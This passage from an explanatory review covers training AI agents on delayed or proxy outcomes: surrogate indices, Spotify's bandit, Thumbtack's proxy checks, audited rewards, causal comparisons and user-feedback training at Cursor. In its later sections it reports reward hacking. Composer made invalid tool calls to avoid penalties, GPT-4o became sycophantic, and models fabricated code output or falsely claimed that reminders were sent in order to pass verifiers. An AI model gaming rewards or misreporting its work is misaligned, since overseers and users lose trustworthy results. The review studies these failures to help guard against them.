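The company learns the first factor within days. It can update the second only when payments arrive, but it can pool payment data from all reminders, so it can apply old results to a new reminder immediately. This again assumes that the reminder affects payment only through the reply.

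Mann and colleagues measure regret, the total extra prediction error compared with the best possible forecaster. Without a surrogate, a forecaster may have to wait out the delay again for each new item, so its worst-case regret grows with the delay multiplied by the number of items. With the two-part forecast, it grows with the delay plus the number of items. If the forecaster makes 100 predictions during the delay and there are 50 items, the product is 5,000 and the sum is 150, leaving out the other factors in the formulas.

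They also tested a version that learns a correction for each item from the late outcomes, in case the assumption is wrong. One test was to predict whether a GitHub project would get at least three commits (saved changes) in the next three weeks, using the number of commits in the first week as the surrogate. After four and a half weeks, the test switched abruptly from quiet projects to busy ones. Both two-part forecasters recovered about 2.5 weeks sooner than one that waited for the full outcome. The version without the correction then settled at a higher error, because the same number of first-week commits pointed to different outcomes for quiet and busy projects.

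A second test used 100 items from an online marketplace, with a surrogate after two days and the outcome after seven. When new items kept appearing, both two-part forecasters did better than waiting for the outcome. When the mix of items changed slowly, waiting did better than the uncorrected version and about as well as the corrected one. The correction therefore seems worth including, though these tests measured only predictions, not decisions based on them.

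### Revising the prediction every day

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole sequence of early evidence to choose podcast recommendations at Spotify. The outcome is the number of days on which someone listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it.

They treat this as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and gets the result only for that option. From complete records of older shows, they estimate typical listening on each of the 60 days and how listening is correlated across days. These estimates form the prior, the starting estimate for a new show before any data arrive. As listeners reach each day, they use Bayes's rule to update the estimate for that day and, through the correlations, for all later days.

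For example, suppose a show's average early and late listening have a correlation of 0.8. Once the early average is known, the standard deviation of the belief about the late average falls to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times its original size. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the algorithm's regret, which here is the listening lost by not always recommending the best show. Before any complete results arrive, this limit shrinks by the same factor.

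The algorithm draws one random value for each show from that show's current probability distribution, then recommends the show with the highest value. This method, called Thompson sampling, tries uncertain shows but drops those that are almost certainly worse.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this with real listening records for 200 shows. The daily-updating algorithm did almost as well as a hypothetical one that had all 60 days of data immediately. An algorithm that used only whether people came back on day 2 did much worse and kept making poor choices. One that waited for full results did about as badly until the first of them arrived, after 60 days. When the simulation replaced one of 60 available shows each day, the daily-updating algorithm had less than half the regret of either alternative.

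Daily updating did no better than waiting when the prior was uninformative, so a company without complete records of similar cases would gain little from this method.

Spotify then ran a two-month experiment involving hundreds of millions of users. The control group's system used only complete 60-day results to estimate how well a show kept its listeners, while the other group's system also used partial records. Using partial records increased the number of days people listened per recommendation displayed by more than 50% for recently released shows and by 7% for all shows together, although people discovered slightly fewer new shows.

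This is unusually strong evidence that partial results can improve a long-term outcome. But the control system had no complete results for new shows and gave them all the same default score for keeping listeners, so the experiment compares partial results with none. It also didn't test Thompson sampling, because the live system ranked shows by their expected score without deliberate exploration.

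### When a good predictor is a bad target

Return to the promise button, which the surrogate index preferred by nine points. Suppose each reminder went to 100 customers, and weeks later the results are these:

| Reminder | Promises | Promises kept | Payments without a promise | All payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Promise button | 60 | 37 | 8 | 45 |

Across the two reminders, 75 of the 100 customers who promised to pay did so, and 30 of the 100 who didn't promise also paid. These rates match the old records, and promising correlates with paying at about +0.45. The button still gets more promises and fewer payments, because customers are less likely to pay after a one-click promise. This is a surrogate paradox, in which the surrogate and the outcome are positively correlated across individuals, but the action that raises the surrogate lowers the outcome.

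Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) work at Thumbtack, an online marketplace that sends users push notifications to prompt a purchase or booking, which may happen weeks later. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* simulates an extreme case of a misleading proxy. Five messages had true success rates evenly spaced from 10% to 30%. The proxy was the true outcome plus some noise and a bonus for each message, with the largest bonus for the worst message.

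The proxy's correlation with the outcome was +0.77 across individuals but −1.0 across the five messages, which it ranked in exactly the wrong order. An algorithm that maximised the proxy chose a message with a 10% success rate. That is half the 20% that picking at random would have averaged, and 67% below the best message's rate. The size of that loss follows from the success rates chosen for the simulation, so it doesn't show how harmful a typical bad proxy would be.

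### Checking a surrogate before training on it

Lee and colleagues propose two main checks, both using past data in which the company assigned messages at random.

The first is alignment, which means that optimising the proxy improves the true outcome. They calculate the average proxy and the average outcome for each message, then correlate the two rankings. If the correlation is clearly negative, they reject the proxy. Otherwise they test it live, because a positive correlation across a few messages isn't proof of alignment. The check needs completed outcomes, so a company still has to wait for at least some of them.

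The check can also miss a bad proxy. In a test on public data, a program had to guess which of seven types of forest grew at a site, using a classifier's confidence as the proxy. Lee and colleagues trained the classifier with more and more weight on rare types. At the middle setting, following the proxy was already 27% less accurate than always guessing the most common type. The correlation was still +0.32 across individual sites and +0.21 across forest types, so the alignment check would have passed this proxy too. The correlation across forest types turned negative only at the next setting. The check can miss such a proxy because it compares only averages, while the program makes a separate guess for each site.

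The second check is learnability, which is whether the algorithm can find the best action from this reward, and how quickly. This depends partly on the reward's density, or how often it gives a usable signal. In another simulation, two rewards favoured the same actions, but one was available every time and the other only 10% of the time. When the algorithm learned step by step, the dense reward was ahead by as much as 50 percentage points early on. Both rewards led to the same policy after training on the full set of past data, so a test on stored data can miss a large difference in live learning.

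Lee and colleagues look for such differences in advance by replaying the past data in order. The algorithm picks a message for each user and learns from the record only if the company had sent that user the same message. With five messages, this discards about four-fifths of the data, so they trust only the shape and order of the learning curves.

Density and alignment can conflict. Completed purchases are the right target but come rarely and late. Rewarding same-day clicks gives more frequent feedback, but it may favor the wrong message. Lee and colleagues advise choosing the densest of the aligned rewards.

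The evidence from Thumbtack's own system is much weaker than the evidence from simulations. Across users, a same-day reward correlated positively with later purchases, but across five messages the correlation was about −0.8. With only five messages, a random ordering would give −0.8 or lower about one time in 15. Measuring the reward over a longer period made that correlation positive, which at least suggests that the timing mattered.

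Thumbtack later ran a new test, also with five messages, using the reward that the checks had selected. As predicted, the old one-day reward would have favoured messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days. However, the new system produced no overall business gain, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the messages being too similar for the choice among them to matter. They didn't randomly assign users to the old or new reward, so it is still unknown whether the checks improved the outcome.

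### Measuring some true outcomes at random

A surrogate that passes these checks can still be systematically wrong. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) corrects these errors by measuring the true outcome in a random sample of cases. After each action, its method, the Audited Surrogate Bandit, receives the surrogate automatically and then decides whether to spend resources measuring the true outcome.

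Let h be the predicted outcome, Y the true outcome and ρ the probability of an audit. Q is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

h + (Q ÷ ρ)(Y − h).

Without an audit, this is just the prediction. With one, it adds the prediction's error, divided by ρ so that the audited case also represents similar cases that nobody audited. The average over audited and unaudited cases is

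(1 − ρ) × h + ρ × [h + (Y − h) ÷ ρ] = h + (Y − h) = Y.

The prediction cancels out, so the corrected reward is right on average even if h is badly wrong. The company must know ρ, which must be above zero wherever the outcome could affect the choice between policies. The decision to audit may depend on the customer's reply, but not on anything else related to whether they pay, such as an employee's hunch.

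For a customer who clicked the promise button, h is 0.75. With ρ = 0.2, the reward is 0.75 without an audit, 2 if an audit finds that the customer paid, and −3 if it finds that they didn't. Only 37 of the 60 promises were kept. The average reward is therefore

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × (0.62 × 2 − 0.38 × 3) = 0.62,

the true rate. With enough audits, the company would learn that the plain reminder works better.

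The price is noise, since rewards of 2 and −3 vary much more than 0 and 1. The part of the variance that depends on auditing is the average of

relevance² × typical error² ÷ ρ.

Relevance measures how much the outcome would help to choose between the candidate policies. It is zero if all the policies would send this customer the same reminder. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between Y and h, given the reply.

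Raising the audit rate ρ slightly for one kind of case reduces this variance by an amount proportional to (relevance × typical error ÷ ρ)². If that reduction were larger for some kinds of case than for others, moving audits to them would lower the variance further. The best plan therefore makes the reduction equal for every kind of case, so ρ should be proportional to relevance × typical error.

Suppose half the customers give a vague reply, with a typical error of 0.4, and half give a firm date, with a typical error of 0.1. If both groups are equally relevant and the company can audit 20% of all replies, it should audit 32% of the vague ones and 8% of the firm ones. Auditing both groups at the same rate would take about a third more audits to reach the same precision. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the typical errors, and bad estimates waste audits but don't bias the reward.

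Lee and Kosorok simulated 100,000 decisions with 3,000 audits. Their method had lower regret than versions that used only relevance, only typical error or neither. They also tried it on KuaiRec, a set of records from a video app. The surrogate was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, and the outcome was the share of the video they watched. The full method improved most on auditing by relevance alone when it could audit 4–8% of cases. With fewer audits, it used nearly all of them to get started, and with many more, its choice of cases mattered less. At some budgets, the full method learned faster but didn't end up with a noticeably better policy.

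This method addresses outcomes that are expensive to measure more directly than outcomes that come late, because paying for an outcome doesn't make it arrive sooner. An audit on day 3 can't reveal a payment that happens on day 30. The company could follow a random sample of customers to the end and use those results to correct its predictions, but the corrections would arrive weeks later.

Audits can be done promptly when the true result already exists but takes a lot of work to check. For example, h could be a model judge's verdict, and Y could be the result of a person's careful inspection of the mail server. If the judge wrongly rejected every reminder with a PDF attachment, random inspections would correct for that error on average, whereas corrections based only on α and β can't. Combining audits with GRPO would take care, because an audited reward of −3 could dominate a group of eight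 attempts. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the same noisy rewards, so its update would no longer be exactly right on average.

### What changes when the agent takes many steps

In these studies, an algorithm makes one choice, such as which message to send or which show to recommend. A computer-use agent may take 200 steps, and its earlier actions can change the situations it faces later. Zhang and colleagues leave problems of this kind to future work.

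Prentice's criterion becomes harder to satisfy, because it must hold for every way the agent might get the same surrogate. One agent may get a promise to pay by explaining the invoice clearly, while another offers a discount or sends the customer five messages in a day. The promises look the same but may lead to different payments. Predicting payment from more of the trajectory could help, if the old records contain enough similar trajectories.

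The alignment check also requires actions that recur. Thumbtack could average thousands of notifications for each of five messages, but an agent's trajectories are rarely identical. A trainer could instead compare agent versions or broad strategies, such as writing to customers individually or using a bulk-mailing tool. There may be only a few of these, and the trainer would then have the same problem as Thumbtack of drawing conclusions from very few averages.

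Training also changes the relation between the surrogate and the outcome. A prediction based on last month's agent may fail for this month's, especially if the new agent has learned to get replies in ways the old one never tried. Random audits can reveal the change only if they continue throughout training and cover the new behaviour. If payments take 30 days to arrive, the company would still be correcting the prediction for an agent it may have already replaced.

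Each outcome must depend on only one attempt. If two agents write to the same customer, or a customer pays one invoice late because another agent persuaded them to pay a different one first, the company can't treat the payments as separate results. Measuring an outcome must also not change it. Lee and Kosorok assume that an audit doesn't affect what happens later, but phoning a customer to ask about a payment also reminds them to pay.

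## How can the agent's own effect be separated from other causes?

Suppose the invoice agent sends 100 reminders and 70 customers pay. If 60 of them would have paid anyway, the agent's effect is 10 payments, even if the company records all 70 accurately. The effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under another action. Likewise, the effect of an agent version is the difference between its result and the result another version would have had on the same task at the same time.

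Each customer either gets the reminder or doesn't, so nobody can observe both results for the same customer. A company can only estimate average effects, using other cases to infer what would have happened otherwise. It also has to state what it is comparing the reminder with, because a reminder may bring in 10 more payments than sending nothing but no more than last year's template would.

Many causes other than the agent can change the result of a computer-use task. Mishra (2026), in *From RL to IRL*, points out that sessions expire, pages load slowly and networks fail. The agent controls how it responds to these problems, but usually not how often they happen. If a new version runs during a week of server trouble and the old one ran the week before, failures caused by the server will count against the new version in a before-and-after comparison.

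### When the better version looks worse

Suppose a new version succeeds on 50% of hard tasks and 90% of easy ones, while the old version succeeds on 40% and 85%. The new version is better at both. But the company gives it mostly difficult work, so 80% of its tasks are hard, compared with 20% for the old version. The overall success rates are

- new version: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%;
- old version: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 85% = 76%.

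The new version looks 18 points worse because difficulty affects both which version gets a task and whether the task succeeds.

A fair comparison applies both versions' success rates to the same mix of tasks. If half the tasks are hard, the new version scores 70% and the old one 62.5%, an effect of +7.5 points. The effect is +9 points on the new version's mix and +6 points on the old version's. A company should therefore say which mix its estimate uses.

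### Repeated attempts from one saved state

The most direct design runs both versions from the same snapshot of a machine. The files, customers and difficulty are then the same for both, so the design identifies the average effect for that task and starting state. GRPO similarly compares attempts at the same task, which keeps the task's difficulty out of the comparison.

The design depends on the snapshot restoring everything that matters, but a snapshot can't undo effects outside the machine. If the first attempt locks an account on someone else's server, the next attempt starts with a locked account. Running the versions in random order at least keeps these effects from always falling on the same version.

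Attempts from the same state still vary by chance. If one version succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts and the other in 8 of 20, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15. Spreading the attempts over many starting states is usually better, because an effect in one state may not hold in others.

### Random assignment of versions

A company can't restore a customer to an earlier state, but it can randomly assign each incoming task to one of two versions of the agent with equal probability. Hard tasks, slow pages and other causes, including unrecorded ones, are then split evenly between the versions, apart from chance. The difference in success rates therefore estimates the average effect over the tasks in the experiment. With 1,000 tasks per version and success rates of 70% and 62.5%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points.

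For this to work, the company has to count every task it assigned. If it discards attempts that time out, a version that times out on tasks it would otherwise fail will look better than it is. The verifier must treat both versions alike. A judge that is lenient with confident closing messages will favour the version that writes more of them. The result of one task also must not depend on which version handled another.

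Random assignment estimates the combined effect of all the differences between the versions. If the new version is both more accurate and faster, the experiment can't show which difference pleased the users.

### Adjustment for recorded task features

If the company has already assigned tasks to versions, it can adjust for the features it recorded. It calculates each version's success rate for each kind of task, then averages those rates over the same mix of tasks, as in the example above. This identifies the effect if the recorded features include everything that influenced both the choice of version and the result, and if each version handled some tasks of every kind.

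The label "hard" may be too crude to correct for all of the bias. If managers sent the longest hard tasks to the new version, adjusting for "hard" removes only part of the bias, and we can't detect the rest from the recorded data.

The company should adjust only for features fixed before the attempt. If the new version succeeds more often because it makes fewer detours, comparing only attempts with the same number of steps would remove part of its advantage.

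### Reweighting what an earlier agent did

An agent also assigns actions, sometimes in a way that misleads. The invoice agent that sent stern reminders mostly to customers in financial trouble is an example. Suppose its records look like this:

| Customers | Reminder | Chance that the agent chose it | Sent | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble | Stern | 80% | 80 | 32 |
| In trouble | Friendly | 20% | 20 | 6 |
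| Others | Stern | 20% | 20 | 18 |
| Others | Friendly | 80% | 80 | 64 |

Overall, 50% of customers paid after a stern reminder and 70% after a friendly one. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each payment by the probability of the action that came before it, so that rare choices count for more:

- stern: (32 ÷ 0.8 + 18 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 200 = 65%;
- friendly: (6 ÷ 0.2 + 64 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 200 = 55%.

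Stern reminders therefore raise payment by 10 points, which matches the difference within each group of customers. The method assumes that the probabilities are right and that they account for everything that influenced both the choice and the payment. It also requires that the agent sometimes took each action in each situation. If the agent had sent only stern reminders to customers in trouble, we couldn't tell from the records how well friendly ones would have worked for them.

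*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that the accuracy of estimates for a new policy depends on how the earlier agent spread its choices. If the earlier agent chose uniformly at random, estimates for a new policy that concentrates on a few good actions can be very inaccurate, because the records contain too few examples of those actions.

The same idea can be used with an old agent's records to estimate how a new agent would have performed. Each trajectory is weighted by its probability under the new agent divided by its probability under the old one. The probabilities of the software's responses cancel out, leaving the product of the probability ratios for the agent's actions.

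These products vary too much to be useful in long tasks. Suppose each step offers two actions, which the old agent picks equally often and the new agent picks 60% and 40% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight grows by 4% per step. For 40-step tasks, 10,000 trajectories from the old agent are about as informative as 2,100 from the new agent, and for 200-step tasks they are about as informative as four.

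*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested reweighting on written answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The task was to rank five versions of a chatbot, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. Standard reweighting ordered pairs of versions correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% of the actual sample size, but raised accuracy to only 47%.

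The remaining problem was coverage. For each new version, Landesberg and Narayan defined a set of typical answers that contained 90% of that version's own answers. Only 19–49% of the old version's answers fell in that set, and reweighting cannot replace answers missing from the records. Generating fresh answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge got 94% of the pairs right. They think reweighting may still work for short outputs, nearly identical versions or choices between a few tools.

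*OTROPE* (2026) points out that many companies can't calculate the weights because model providers often don't reveal the probabilities, and it proposes a method that doesn't need them. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead trains a simulator on the old trajectories and runs the new agent in it. The estimate depends on whether the simulator responds correctly to actions the old agent seldom took.

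### Instruments

Sometimes a company can't randomise an action but can randomise something that encourages it. Suppose a random half of the invoice agent's instructions mention the bulk-mailing tool. The mention raises use of the tool from 20% to 60% of attempts, and payments from 50% to 54%. The estimated effect of using the tool is

(54 − 50) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.1, or 10 points.

The mention is an instrument, a source of random variation in the action. This calculation identifies the tool's average effect in attempts where the mention led the agent to use it. It assumes that the mention never stops the agent from using the tool when it otherwise would have, and that the mention affects payments only by changing whether the agent uses the tool. If the mention also made the agent check addresses more carefully, the calculation would wrongly attribute that benefit to the tool.

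A weak instrument makes the estimate unstable. If the mention raised use of the tool by only 2 percentage points, a one-point error in the payment rate would move the estimate by 50 points.

The past experiments that Bibaut and colleagues use to correct surrogates are also instruments, here for the early signal. Their method assumes that hidden differences between people don't change the signal's effect on the outcome in a way that distorts the average.

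### When agents affect one another's results

All of these designs are harder to interpret when agents interfere with one another. Suppose both versions of the invoice agent work in the same customer account. The new version starts early, contacts the customers who are easiest to reach and marks them as reminded, so the old version gets only those who are hard to reach. The new version then looks much better, even if replacing the old one everywhere would bring in few extra payments. Interference can also hide a real gain, for example if the new version corrects wrong addresses and the old version's reminders then get through more often too.

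The company can assign each account to one version, so that the two versions never edit the same records. This works if the accounts don't affect one another, but it reduces the independent evidence. Suppose 1,000 tasks come from 20 accounts with 50 tasks each, and results within an account have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large as with independent tasks, so the 1,000 tasks provide about as much evidence as 170 independent ones.

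### What users' reactions measure

Live use provides a lot of feedback, and it can come from people who know what they wanted. But each reaction can have causes other than the quality of the agent's work.

| Reaction | Usual reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the result | It was right | The user didn't check it |
| Edits the result | It was partly wrong | The user changed their mind |
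| Undoes the action | It was wrong | The user was trying something out |
| Gives a high rating | The user was satisfied | Dissatisfied users didn't bother to rate |
| Comes back | The agent is useful | The first attempt failed |

Selection can greatly distort ratings. Suppose 80% of 1,000 users are satisfied, but only 2% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 10% of dissatisfied users. The company gets 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so only 44% are positive.

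If the company knew the two response rates, it could divide each group's number of responses by that group's rate to recover 800 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied users. To estimate the rates, it could pick users at random and follow up until nearly all of them answer.

Randomly assigning versions doesn't solve this, because a version can change who responds. If a new version ends with a friendly request for feedback, and satisfied users then rate 4% of the time instead of 2%, 62% of the ratings will be positive, even though no more users are satisfied than before.

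Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, ran a small pilot of a health coach that could search the web, run code or send email. Seven students rated 280 of its 350 responses, and Ozolcer and Bae tried to correct for both the missing ratings and the agent's choices. Responses that used a tool averaged 4.02 stars and the others 4.38, possibly because questions that need a tool are harder.

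Ozolcer and Bae therefore reweighted the logged choices of tool and writing style. They adjusted for missing ratings with the same form of correction used for random audits. An auditor sets the probability of an audit, but Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate each response's chance of being rated from recorded features. If satisfaction affects who rates in ways those features don't capture, the correction can't remove the resulting bias.

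Always using a tool had the highest estimated combined score of any policy, 0.30 compared with 0.04 for never using one, though the 95% intervals overlapped. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using tools lowered both estimated satisfaction and the objective score. There were only seven users across four groups, so this finding may be based on one or two people.

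### Cursor Tab: learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor, a code editor, trains directly on its users' reactions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

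0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

In this design, the model samples its action at random given the code on the screen, and the draw doesn't depend on whether the user is tired or in a hurry. Such user factors therefore add noise to the training update but don't bias it. The update stays unbiased only if the samples come from the model being updated, so Cursor has to release each new version before collecting data for the next step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

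The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Jain doesn't report randomly assigning users to the old and new models, so other changes may have contributed.

The two figures also suggest that users accepted about as many suggestions as before. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would accept about 38% of them, or 30 again. The main benefit was probably fewer interruptions, which the reward was meant to achieve. Acceptance doesn't show whether users kept the code.

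### Cursor Composer: edits that last

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. The loop takes about five hours, and feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit.

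Cursor ran an A/B test that randomly split traffic between versions of Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. This is better evidence than Tab's, although Jackson and colleagues don't give the sample size, the margins of error or whether they randomised users or single requests. Users may have complained less partly because the agent was faster.

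Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the reward didn't account for them, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success is worth +1 and failure −1. A real attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call gets no penalty. Training makes real attempts less likely, so invalid calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

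Cursor's Composer model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. If Cursor had looked only at the quality of completed edits, it might have seen an improvement.

### OpenClaw-RL: learning from the next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its signal from whatever follows an action, such as a user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. A judge model scores the action +1, −1 or 0 based on what followed. If the reply contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a hint, which training uses much as *ComputerSD* uses written advice.

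In live use, each prompt gets only one response, so the system has no other attempts to compare it with and uses the judge's vote as the advantage. If a user complains about everything, every response scores −1. This effect averages out over enough random responses, but the system updates after only 16 samples.

The judge can also attribute a reply to the wrong cause. Its instructions count any request for a change as negative, even though the user may simply have had a new idea. They count a tool result without errors as positive, so an invoice agent that opened the wrong customer's record could get +1.

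In the personalisation experiment, a language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preferred style. The measure was the number of sessions the agent needed until its first reply matched that style three sessions in a row. When the users shared one model, training on both votes and hints took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for votes alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Two memory systems that leave the model unchanged took 14.5 and 14.9. The advantage of training on both over the memory systems depended on users sharing a model. When each user had a separate model, training on both took 15.0 sessions and the memory systems took 15.1.

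These figures are averages over five runs, and the researchers didn't randomly assign any real users. Simulated users let researchers repeat the same situation with each method, much like restoring a saved state, but Jackson and colleagues warn that people are harder to simulate than computers. The preferences were simple, such as no bold text, at least 100 tokens or warm phrases like "well done!", so the results don't show that the work itself improved.

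Wang and colleagues also trained a desktop agent on OSWorld. Adding the judge's step rewards to the outcome reward raised success on the training tasks from 31% to 33%. In a separate test with tool use, training on hints made responses longer until half hit the length limit. Capping the size of the hint-based updates reduced that share to 20%.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

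Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users' reactions were positive. The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The A/B test may well have measured approval correctly. Random assignment can show that a new version causes more approval, but not that approval is the right outcome to measure. Users may like an answer that harms them, and the harm may appear only later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would bring back the problem of delayed outcomes.

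The cause of the sycophancy is uncertain. The update combined several changes, including to memory and data freshness, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the ratings reward. To identify that reward's effect, OpenAI could train otherwise identical models with and without it, randomly assign users to them and measure sycophancy directly.

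## What happens when the agent learns to satisfy the signal instead of the task?

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. Cursor's Composer did this by making invalid tool calls, without needing to understand the loophole.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally defined a proxy reward as hackable if, for some pair of policies, switching from one to the other raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. The milestone reward from the invoice example is hackable because it gives more reward for the safe route, which never sends a reminder, than for the risky route, which often does. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can adopt any policy, including random mixtures of actions, an informative proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward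 does. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable in principle, so the practical question is whether training leads the agent to exploit it.

### Errors the agent can repeat

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors, whose rate stays constant during training, from systematic errors, which depend on a feature of the question or answer, such as a keyword. An agent that controls that feature can learn to produce it.

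Suppose 5% of attempts at the invoice task succeed, 93% fail and report the failure, and 2% fail but end with "All 12 reminders sent". The verifier passes every success and every attempt that ends with that message. Its α is 2 ÷ 95, or about 2%, and its D is about 0.98, better than any judge described so far.

Suppose training makes all passing attempts more common in equal proportion, until only passing attempts remain. Then 5 ÷ 7, or 71%, of attempts succeed, and the other 29% are false claims. Every remaining failure passes, so α is 100% and D is 0, although the verifier hasn't changed. If the message is easier to learn than the task, the share of false claims will be even higher. If the verifier had passed 2% of failures at random, the agent would have had nothing to learn from the errors, and α would still be 2%.

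The trainer therefore has to measure α again on the trained agent. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training. A measurement made only at the start can miss an exploitable error. Sumyk and Kosovan, for example, used a calibration sample of 840 attempts. If the verifier wrongly accepts a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of that size has a 92% chance of containing no example of it. The two million attempts in one of the largest CUA-Gym runs would contain about 200 examples, even if the behaviour never became more common.

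### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with known answers, and deliberately put errors into the verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and then improved almost as usual. One verifier rejected everything written in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

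False passes did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with a verifier that passed any answer containing "Certainly" and 0.6% with one that passed any answer containing "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. Adding "Certainly" didn't interfere with solving the problem, so the model added the word and kept most of its arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output.

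The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict how training turned out. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, performance plateaued. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range by accepting errors on only one side of the right answer. This verifier passed fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, probably because it taught the model to aim too high or too low.

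Rad and colleagues' theory predicts steady progress whenever D is positive, but it assumes α stays fixed. With the distance-based verifier, α rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps.

### Why the highest scores can be the least reliable

A judge that gives graded scores has a related problem, because selecting the highest scores also selects errors that happen to be favourable. Suppose the true value of attempts has variance V, and the judge adds an error with variance E. If true value and error are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, then

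expected true value = proxy score × V ÷ (V + E).

The factor is V / (V + E), the covariance between the true value and the score divided by the variance of the score. If V and E are both 1, an attempt with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2. That is lower than the score, but the expected true value still rises with the score, so more selection keeps helping.

This changes when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the judge is exactly right in 99% of attempts and makes a normally distributed error with variance 100 in the other 1%. The overall variance of the errors is still 1, but the expected true values are very different:

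| Proxy score | Normal errors | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With rare large errors, scores of 2 and 3 are more trustworthy than before, but a score of 5 almost always comes from an error and provides very little information about the attempt's true value. If the errors follow a power law, the expected true value approaches the average of all attempts, which is zero, as the score grows. It can fall below average if the agent has to sacrifice the task to trigger the error, as in the "python" experiment.

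Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human preferences and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the gold score followed

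gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers are from the model's usual ones, and a and b are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Independent normal errors can't explain this fall, because they would still leave the highest-scoring answers best on average.

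### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Some verifier errors recur throughout training without the model learning to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested this by training models on the same 250 programming tasks with two different rewards. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 stricter tests per task. Everything else was the same, and each reward was run with five random seeds.

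In the main experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the stricter ones. But on tasks outside the training set, the models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. A loss below 1.5 points had been defined in advance as acceptable.

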